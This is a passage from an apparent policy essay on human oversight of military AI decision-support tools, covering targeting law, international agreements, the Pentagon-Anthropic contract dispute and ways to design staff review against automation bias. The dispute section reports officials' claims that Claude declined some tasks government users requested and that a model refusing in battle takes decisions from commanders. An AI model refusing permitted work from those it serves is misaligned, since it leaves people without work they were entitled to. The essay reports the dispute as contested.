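This means that what counts as feasible depends on the tools available, so better software can increase what the law requires of the people using it. When staff had to search paper archives to learn what a building was used for, a commander in a hurry might reasonably have skipped the search. If a program can compare every target with a public map overnight, skipping the comparison is harder to excuse.

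Proportionality is the hardest of these rules to automate. Suppose an enemy division can cross a river by any of three bridges, and planners expect a strike on each bridge to kill four civilians. Destroying one or two bridges gains almost nothing, because the division will use another. A program that assesses each strike separately compares four deaths with a negligible advantage and rejects all three strikes. If it instead assesses the strikes together, it compares 12 deaths with the advantage of stopping a division and may approve them.

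Several states have declared that they judge military advantage from the attack as a whole, which favours the second calculation. But a staff could define "the attack" as the entire campaign, and then almost any number of deaths would look small beside the advantage. Someone has to decide where an attack begins and ends before a program can compare deaths with advantage. The advantage also changes with the situation. Once the division has crossed, an attack that causes the same 12 deaths might only delay its supply trucks.

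People also disagree on how to weigh military advantage against civilian injury. In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia thought it unlikely that a human-rights lawyer and an experienced commander would assign the same relative values to the two. The tribunal's judges later asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected. That test uses the information available at the time, so the outcome of a strike, even one that kills nobody, does not by itself determine whether it was lawful.

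None of this proves that people apply the rule well. The committee's remark could even support using a published formula, which would at least treat similar strikes alike. But a formula also produces answers in cases its designers did not foresee, and a commander who follows it in such a case still has the legal duty.

### A declaration, a draft and a sentence about nuclear weapons

International texts on military AI are numerous but add relatively little. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, most clearly covers software that only makes recommendations, since it explicitly includes decision-support systems. It also calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. This comes closer than most texts to addressing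 the problems in Gaza and at Minab, but a government could satisfy the training requirement with a half-day course.

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Drafts from the talks in 2024 and 2025 called for human judgement and control suited to the context, and listed reducing automation bias among operators as one way to support it. The drafts deal with weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, so they would not cover an officer approving a list from Lavender or Maven.

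Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on its legal status. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the conference gave them two more years to develop the text and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference's president, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*, said states will decide at the end whether the instrument is binding, non-binding or a mixture.

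Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Decisions need consensus, so one objector can block them. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, while the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. Both reactions are fair, because the states have agreed to draft a text after more than ten years of discussion, but the countries with the most to give up have not agreed to be bound by it.

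The US-China statement is narrower still. Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was welcome from two rivals, but it required little change from either, since neither had announced a plan to let a machine decide. It also covers only the final decision, not the assessment of warnings, which was Petrov's task. A president who ordered a nuclear strike because of a faulty machine assessment would still comply with it.

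American guidance from October 2024 had gone further, forbidding agencies to remove a human in the loop from actions critical to informing or executing the president's nuclear decisions. The June 2026 memorandum rescinded the Biden memorandum behind that guidance, along with "associated guidance", so the ban appears to have lapsed. The new memorandum's classified annex or later policy may contain a replacement.

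| Text | Legal force | Who has accepted it | What would count as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Internal policy, which the Pentagon enforces and can change | The US Department of Defense | Using an autonomous weapon without a required approval or waiver |
| Laws of war | Binding law, with criminal liability for some violations | All states for customary rules, and over 170 for Additional Protocol I | Attacking without a feasible check, or expecting excessive civilian harm and attacking anyway |
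| Political Declaration | None | More than 50 states, but not China or Russia | Failing to carry out the measures, though no body judges this |
| UN text | None so far | Agreement on elements only | Nothing yet |
| US-China statement | None | The two presidents in 2024, without a signed treaty | Leaving a nuclear launch decision to a machine, which outsiders might never discover |

### The Acceleration Strategy and the dispute with Anthropic

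While diplomats were discussing limits, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to adopt AI faster. His AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 called for the military to get new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and made Agent Network, a battle management project, one of its priorities. He judged that the risk of moving too slowly outweighed the risk of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend.

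His reason was competition with other powers, which has some force because a commander with poor software may also get soldiers and civilians killed. The strategy did not repeal Directive 3000.09, under which operators are supposed to understand a system's limits in realistic conditions. But 30 days is little time to learn those limits, especially if officers have to start again with each new model.

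The strategy also required AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", which led to a dispute with Anthropic. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post based on a later court opinion, describes how the dispute unfolded. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and demanded that the company accept the requirement within three days. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

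Anthropic says AI is not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The company also accuses the government of punishing it for its views.

The Pentagon argues that a supplier should not be able to limit a lawful military operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, objected to private companies inserting their opinions in the chain of command, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Officials also said that a system relying on Claude might fail during a mission and lead to deaths. Claude had declined some tasks that government users requested, and Anthropic had questioned whether its contract allowed the use of Claude in a particular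 overseas operation.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, made under a different law, by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals judges did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive. They held that the second law does not require a bad motive, and that Hegseth's concern only had to be reasonable. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that Congress meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

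Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, warning that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted a rehearing because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

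The Pentagon has a stronger case that the government, rather than companies, should set the limits than that the present limits are sufficient. Voters can remove a government but not a company's managers, and a model that unexpectedly refuses a task in battle takes a decision away from the commander. But "any lawful use" adds no limits beyond those in the law, and neither the laws of war nor Directive 3000.09 expressly requires a person to approve each attack. A contract was one of the few ways an outsider could require that approval.

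White House policy has since closed off this route. The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system that US forces depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, subject to temporary waivers.

Neither outcome of the case would help an officer reviewing a target list much, because Anthropic's military restriction concerned autonomous weapons, and people approved the targets in the work Claude reportedly did inside Maven.

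### One minute for each building

Most of these texts require little of the person who decides, as an invented case shows. Planning software ranks 60 buildings for attack, and an officer has an hour to review them. She sees each building's rank, its location and a database label that reads "barracks", and she approves all 60.

These texts are all compatible with an officer having one minute, one source and no practical way to say no. She has probably not breached Directive 3000.09, because the software is not a weapon. Her government may have failed to follow the Political Declaration if it never warned her about automation bias, but it would face no consequences. The UN drafts would not apply, since a person selected the targets, and the US-China statement concerns nuclear weapons.

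The laws of war are the exception. She may have broken their duty to verify targets if a recent photograph of each building was available on the next screen, because she could feasibly have looked at it. The duty also covers the people who planned the attack, so a superior who set the pace of one building a minute may share the blame. The old law is therefore a better safeguard than any of the newer texts on AI, at least as written.

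The weak point of the rule that attackers must do everything feasible to check a target is the word "feasible". An army that has cut its analysts can claim that more checking was impossible, although it created the shortage itself. Courts and investigators also apply the rule after the attack, often without access to the records. A rule that let an officer refuse any target whose label nobody had checked in five years would help her more when she is under pressure.

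Governments that resist such rules argue that fixed standards would not suit every weapon and situation. A ten-minute minimum for each decision would be easy to meet when the target is a building, but it would prevent a ship from defending itself against a missile due in 40 seconds. An enemy could also exploit a standard that became public. If an army always took half an hour to review a target, enemy launch crews could avoid being hit by moving every 20 minutes.

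This is a good argument against one standard for everything, but a weaker one against different standards for different kinds of decision. The Pentagon already writes rules that make such distinctions. Directive 3000.09 names the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon, but exempts supervised defences against incoming missiles because those cannot wait. A targeting rule could likewise exempt self-defence and fleeting targets, but require a recent image and a second source not derived from the first when the target is a fixed building chosen days in advance.

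Precise rules have a drawback too, because staff may follow them without serving their purpose. A reviewer who must spend at least ten minutes on a target can approve it after one minute and spend the other nine on something else, and a requirement for two sources may be met with two copies of one report. Governments that want to keep the standard flexible could instead require a headquarters to record how long each review took, how old the evidence was and how often reviewers refused approval. An inspector could then judge whether the level of human judgement had been appropriate.

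## How to design a team so that a person can override the machine

An officer who has one minute for each building, and only a label to look at, can make little use of the right to refuse the machine's recommendation. A headquarters can make that right more useful by how it divides the work, lays out the screen, arranges checks and trains its people. Most experiments on these choices used civilians doing short online tasks, so they are better evidence of the direction of a design's effect than of how large it would be for officers.

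### Dividing the decision

In *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield* (2021), three US Air Force officers, DeWees, Umphres and Tung, split a choice into four steps: list the alternatives, list the possible results of each, estimate how likely each result is, and decide how much each result is worth. Selecting an option is then arithmetic, as with plans A and B. They would have people alone set the values and leave the first three steps mostly to software, because people are bad at estimating probabilities, especially for chains of events.

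In one example, a commander assigns 1,000 points to destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and −500 to losing a fighter jet. Destroying one carrier without loss and destroying two carriers while losing two fighters both score 1,000. A commander who clearly prefers one of these outcomes has entered the wrong numbers and should change them. Before an operation, staff could ask the commander to compare a dozen such pairs and correct the weights wherever the answers don't match the scores.

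DeWees and colleagues argue for this design but do not test it. One drawback is that commanders must assign a numerical value to lives, and they may avoid doing so or choose the number carelessly. DeWees and colleagues also suggest storing the values in advance so that software can act at machine speed, but then the commander may be absent when the situation changes. Software that generates the options can also omit one, so staff should add at least one plan of their own before the software ranks them.

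### What the screen shows

A useful display for a building on a target list would give the source of the building's label, the date of the last image and the date somebody last checked the record. For a battle plan, it would also show which alternatives the software rejected and why, so that an officer could see that a safer road was rejected because it would have missed the deadline by half an hour. The display would show forecasts as ranges.

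Adding a written explanation to a machine's answer can make people defer to the machine more. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults hard factual questions, with answers from a supposed language model. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
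|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants accepted a right answer | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Participants accepted a wrong answer | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, though participants opened a link only about a quarter of the time. Overall, participants often accepted wrong answers because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

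Participants followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. An explanation is therefore more useful if it contains facts that a reader can compare, but a fluent and consistent one may only reassure the reader.

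The best display also depends on how reliable the software is. On these figures, adding an explanation to the sources produces more correct decisions than showing the sources alone if the software is right more than about 57% of the time. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, the explanation is worth adding only when the software is right at least about 93% of the time. These thresholds come from trivia questions, so an army should not copy them, but it could calculate its own in the same way.

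More information also takes more time to read, and it can hide what matters. When Air France Flight 447 stalled over the Atlantic in 2009, its computer warned the pilots, but among so many other alerts that they struggled to recognise what was happening. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, use the crash to show that a poor interface can cause even highly trained users to fail. A target screen should probably show the age of the record in large type and keep most of the rest one click away.

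### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

Officials in Catalonia use software called RisCanvi to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. The software shows its assessment first, and an official then confirms or changes it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites reporting that officials disagree with the software only 3.2% of the time, although only about 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. Officials therefore rarely use their power to change an assessment, but the low rate of disagreement does not show how many mistakes get through, because the software may be right about most low-risk prisoners.

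Agudo and colleagues had 150 people in Spain judge three criminal cases from witness statements, some before seeing a supposed AI system's assessment and others after. The assessment was right in two cases and wrong in the third. In the third case, 66.2% of the participants who judged before seeing the assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged after.

When the AI was right, judging before seeing its advice led to worse results: only 35.1% of those who judged first got both of the other cases right, compared with 63.2% of those who saw the correct advice first. In the third case, the benefit of judging first shrank once that group saw the wrong advice and had to confirm or change their answers. Of that group, 43.2% then gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of those who saw the advice first, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

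It may not be enough to ask an officer for a first view and then let the same officer revise it. A headquarters could keep the first view on record and send any disagreement with the software to someone else.

AI advice influences experts too. *Stuck on Suggestions*, a 2026 study of pathology experts, found that they gave AI advice an average weight of 0.51, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. They moved towards the advice whether it would improve or worsen their own assessment, and they seemed to move further under time pressure.

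*To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared ordinary AI explanations with several designs that force people to think, for instance by making them decide before seeing the AI's advice or wait for it. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. When the AI was wrong, they followed it 64% of the time with ordinary explanations and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. There was no significant difference between the forcing designs, so the result does not show that deciding first works best.

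On those cases, people without AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% for people with the forcing designs and 8% for people with ordinary explanations. Over all cases, though, people with AI did better than people without it. If these proportions held, an army that removed the software to avoid its mistakes would lose more than it gained.

Users may dislike forcing designs, which slow them down to reduce over-reliance on the AI. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) reports that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that best reduced over-reliance, but the figures in the original study are milder. Users found the forcing designs more complex, though the difference in how much they wanted to use them was not statistically significant. Participants who trusted the AI more also tended to do worse when it was wrong,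 so an officer's satisfaction with a system is a poor measure of its safety.

Writing down a view could also make a commander stubborn. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people who were surer of their first answer were less likely to adopt the AI's, even after the analysis adjusted for whether the person or the AI was right. The analysis covered only 27 people and did not test whether committing to an answer makes people surer of it. Still, a headquarters might ask for a rough preference and a reason, which are easier to abandon than a finished plan.

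### A second reviewer with different evidence

A second reviewer adds little if both people read the same database entry. At Minab, one reviewer could have had the target record and the other only a recent image and a public map. The second reviewer would have had to describe the building before learning its label.

The US Navy builds some independence into its Aegis crews. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that several qualified sailors take part in identifying a radar contact, even when the system could do it automatically. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the identification equipment may be faulty and advises getting as many aircraft as possible to look at the contact. The aircraft would provide evidence that the ship's own sensors cannot. This is more useful than having several sailors repeat one report, as may have happened on the Vincennes.

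A reviewer who sees many cases together can also notice patterns that don't show in any single case. In Britain, a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local post offices. Any one shortfall might have looked like theft, but so many postmasters were unlikely to have become thieves. Similarly, an analyst who found that five targets in one district were based on old records would have reason to doubt a sixth target there.

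More reviewers will also reject more good recommendations. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 were right, one reviewer stopped 25 of the 50 wrong ones and rejected 38 of the right ones. Suppose a second reviewer is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, and either reviewer can reject a target alone. Together they would stop about 37 wrong recommendations and reject about 74 right ones. The first reviewer rejects about 1.5 right recommendations for each wrong one stopped, while adding the second rejects about 2.9 more for each additional wrong one stopped. Sending disagreements to a third person would recover some of the right recommendations but take still more time.

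### Who may refuse

Software designers can decide what happens when nobody acts. If a target stays on the list unless somebody objects, a distracted officer can cause a strike. Designers can have the software remove any target that an officer hasn't approved, so that the same distraction causes a delay instead.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, while the Navy gave people a larger role in a system with very similar functions. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita use this contrast to show that an organisation can choose how much its people defer to a machine. The Patriot and Vincennes shoot-downs are not evidence that either choice is safer, and the services also faced different threats.

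Formal authority to override the machine may not help an officer who expects to suffer for using it. An officer who refuses a sound target takes the blame alone, while blame for a bad target is shared by everyone who approved it. An officer whose superiors shout for more targets, as one Israeli officer described, can see that wrongly approving a target is safer for a career than wrongly refusing one. None of the experiments described above gave participants a superior officer or a promotion to lose, so the results may overestimate how often people would refuse in a real headquarters.

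An army could let any reviewer postpone a planned strike, and require a more senior officer to give written reasons for overruling the reviewer. Inspectors could check a sample of approvals as well as postponements, so that approving a strike would also carry some risk for the reviewer. Strikes in self-defence would need an exemption from these rules.

*AI for Military Decision Making*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes that units appoint a "responsible AI officer" to record system flaws and user mistakes and report them to a higher authority. It compares this to how the services already report accidents. The proposal would help preserve evidence, but an officer whose promotion depends on the unit's commander might hesitate to report that commander. Reporting to someone outside the unit would reduce this problem.

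If refusing is easy, some people will refuse too often. A reviewer who dislikes the war or fears blame could hold up sound targets. The army would have to judge reviewers by how often the evidence they had justified their refusals, which takes more work than counting refusals.

### Practice with a faulty machine, and without one

*The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading*, a 2026 opinion piece in Military Times, argues that people who only approve a machine's actions lose the skills they need to supervise it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat have a similar fear about commanders.

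Flight 447 gives this some support. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot shut off, and the crew then stalled the aircraft. Automation had made such emergencies rare, so pilots had little experience handling them. It had also made flying much safer, so there is good reason to keep it but have pilots practise flying without it.

A planning staff could hold one exercise a month with paper maps and no machine recommendations. In other exercises, trainers could add known faults, such as an old label, a missing constraint or a decoy convoy. Trainers would have to vary the faults, because staff who always see an old label will learn to look only for old labels.

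CSET recommends exams for operators involved in lethal operations and regular certification of whole units. It also wants commanders to set when, where and under what circumstances staff may use a tool. These limits would give an officer a clear reason to switch the tool off when conditions change.

Training has to change when the software does. Boeing added a flight-control program to its 737 Max without explaining it well to pilots, and problems involving the program led to two crashes that killed 346 people. A headquarters that receives a new language model every few months faces a similar problem. Retesting everyone after each update would be expensive. A short test on the most important changes would cost less, but someone would first have to identify them.

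### How many people a target list needs

If a proper review takes 30 minutes, reviewing a list of 1,000 targets takes 500 reviewer-hours. To finish within 24 hours, a headquarters would need about 21 people working without a break, or 63 people working eight hours each.

| Arrangement | Reviewer-hours | People needed, at eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer per target, within a day | 500 | 63 |
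| Two reviewers per target, within a day | 1,000 | 125 |
| One reviewer per target, over ten days | 500 | 7 |
| A three-minute recheck of every target on the last day | 50 | 7 |

The 30-minute review time is an assumption, and the number of reviewers needed depends heavily on it. The Washington Post reported that Israeli reviews took from three minutes to five hours. If each of the 1,000 reviews took three minutes, seven people could finish them in a day, but at five hours each the headquarters would need 625 people.

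Commanders set review capacity when they decide staffing, usually before any reviewer sees a target. Centcom's civilian-harm team had ten people before the cuts. At half an hour per target, they would have needed just over six days to review 1,000 targets. The one person left after the cuts would have needed about two months. If new software doubles the number of targets but not the number of reviewers, the team has to either halve the time it spends on each target or leave half of them unreviewed.

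Armies can review many fixed targets months before a war, so reviews do not have to be rushed even if the opening attack is fast. With ten days' notice, seven people could review the whole list and then recheck it on the last day. Early reviews go out of date, however, so the recheck is useful only if reviewers look for changes rather than spend three minutes confirming last year's label. For example, they might notice a new playground by comparing two images.

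Early review also does little for targets that move or appear during the battle. A hundred new targets on the last day would take another 50 reviewer-hours, or seven more people. A headquarters could keep some reviewers free for such targets, as a brigade keeps a reserve, but they would look idle on most days and their jobs might be among the first to be cut.

### The argument for a smaller headquarters

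Some military writers want fewer people in headquarters. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that large central staffs are vulnerable because China plans to disrupt American command with cyberattacks, electronic warfare and long-range strikes. It examines three kinds of AI-enabled staff and finds an "adaptive" model the most effective and resilient. It concludes that small staffs can produce better options faster than large traditional ones, provided people can verify the recommendations and take over if networks fail.

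War on the Rocks accepts much of this. A large team of careful reviewers can't do its job if a missile hits its building. A smaller staff needs less equipment and sends out fewer signals, so it is easier to move and harder for drones to find. The war in Ukraine has shown how much that matters.

But a smaller staff has fewer people to spare when a section chief is killed or a network goes down. It may also come to trust polished plans that its officers did not write and cannot easily check. An enemy who feeds the software false signals and decoy formations could then mislead the whole headquarters without breaking into the system. The article therefore recommends cutting mainly the people who collect data and prepare briefings, and keeping the experienced officers who can challenge the software's results.

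That division is sensible for the next few years, but it could later leave an army short of the experienced officers it wants to keep. Officers often learn to doubt reports by spending years writing them. If software takes over that junior work, the army will need another way to develop this experience, and practice without the machine may be only a partial substitute.

RAND's 2025 study for the US Army is relevant to how long a team should stay together. If good staffs learn their commander's needs over time, keeping people together may matter as much as how many there are. A stable team of ten might challenge its commander better than thirty officers who change jobs every year, but the smaller team would lose more of its knowledge each time someone left.

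Some of the conflict goes away if the reviewers can work far from the fighting. A small forward staff could direct the battle while a larger remote team checks fixed targets in advance. The forward staff would still need enough skill to refuse a plan when the link to that team fails.

### How to test the team

War on the Rocks proposes turning one headquarters into a testbed for AI-enabled staff designs. To show whether a design lets people override the software well, the trial would need to compare the whole team's decisions. The published DASH results mostly do not make this comparison.

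| Measure | How to obtain it | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations caught | Plant errors and count how many the team rejects or corrects | Whether review stops mistakes |
| Right recommendations rejected | Count rejections of sound recommendations | Whether the team is selective or merely suspicious |
| Time taken | Measure from the arrival of the raw data to the order | The full cost of the design, including data preparation |
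| Performance with corrupted data | Repeat the task with old labels, decoys and false signals, then with the software switched off | Whether the team notices the problem and can work without the tool |

The share of errors caught means little by itself, because a reviewer who rejects half of all recommendations at random will catch about half of the wrong ones. Judging calibrated reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls appropriate reliance, therefore requires looking at the first two measures together.

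The rate of agreement with the software can also mislead, because people may have reached the same answer on their own, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) warns. A trial could record people's decisions before they see the software's recommendations, but writing them down may change how people behave. It could instead have a separate group do the same task without recommendations, as *To Trust or to Think* did.

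Planted errors have to be rare enough to seem realistic, so a trial has to be large. If a team catches 5 out of 10 errors, its true rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 81%. Researchers would need roughly 93 errors per design to distinguish reliably between a design that catches half of the errors and one that catches 70%. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, that means about 1,860 recommendations per design, or 930 reviewer-hours at 30 minutes each. Planting errors more often would shorten the trial but also warn the reviewers that something was wrong.

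Some failures are harder to plant in a trial. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) compares AI advice on starting a war with codes that keep messages secret. A code has clearly failed if the enemy reads the messages and acts on them. But after a government starts a war on bad advice, nobody can rerun events to see what would have happened otherwise, so no trial can score that kind of judgement against a known answer.

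A trial can test whether people notice that the aim has changed. Halfway through an exercise, the organisers could tell the staff that the government wants no fighting in the town for two days, but leave the planning software's objective function unchanged. The software would keep recommending the attack. The organisers could then record who noticed the conflict, how long they took, and whether the order to attack went out anyway.
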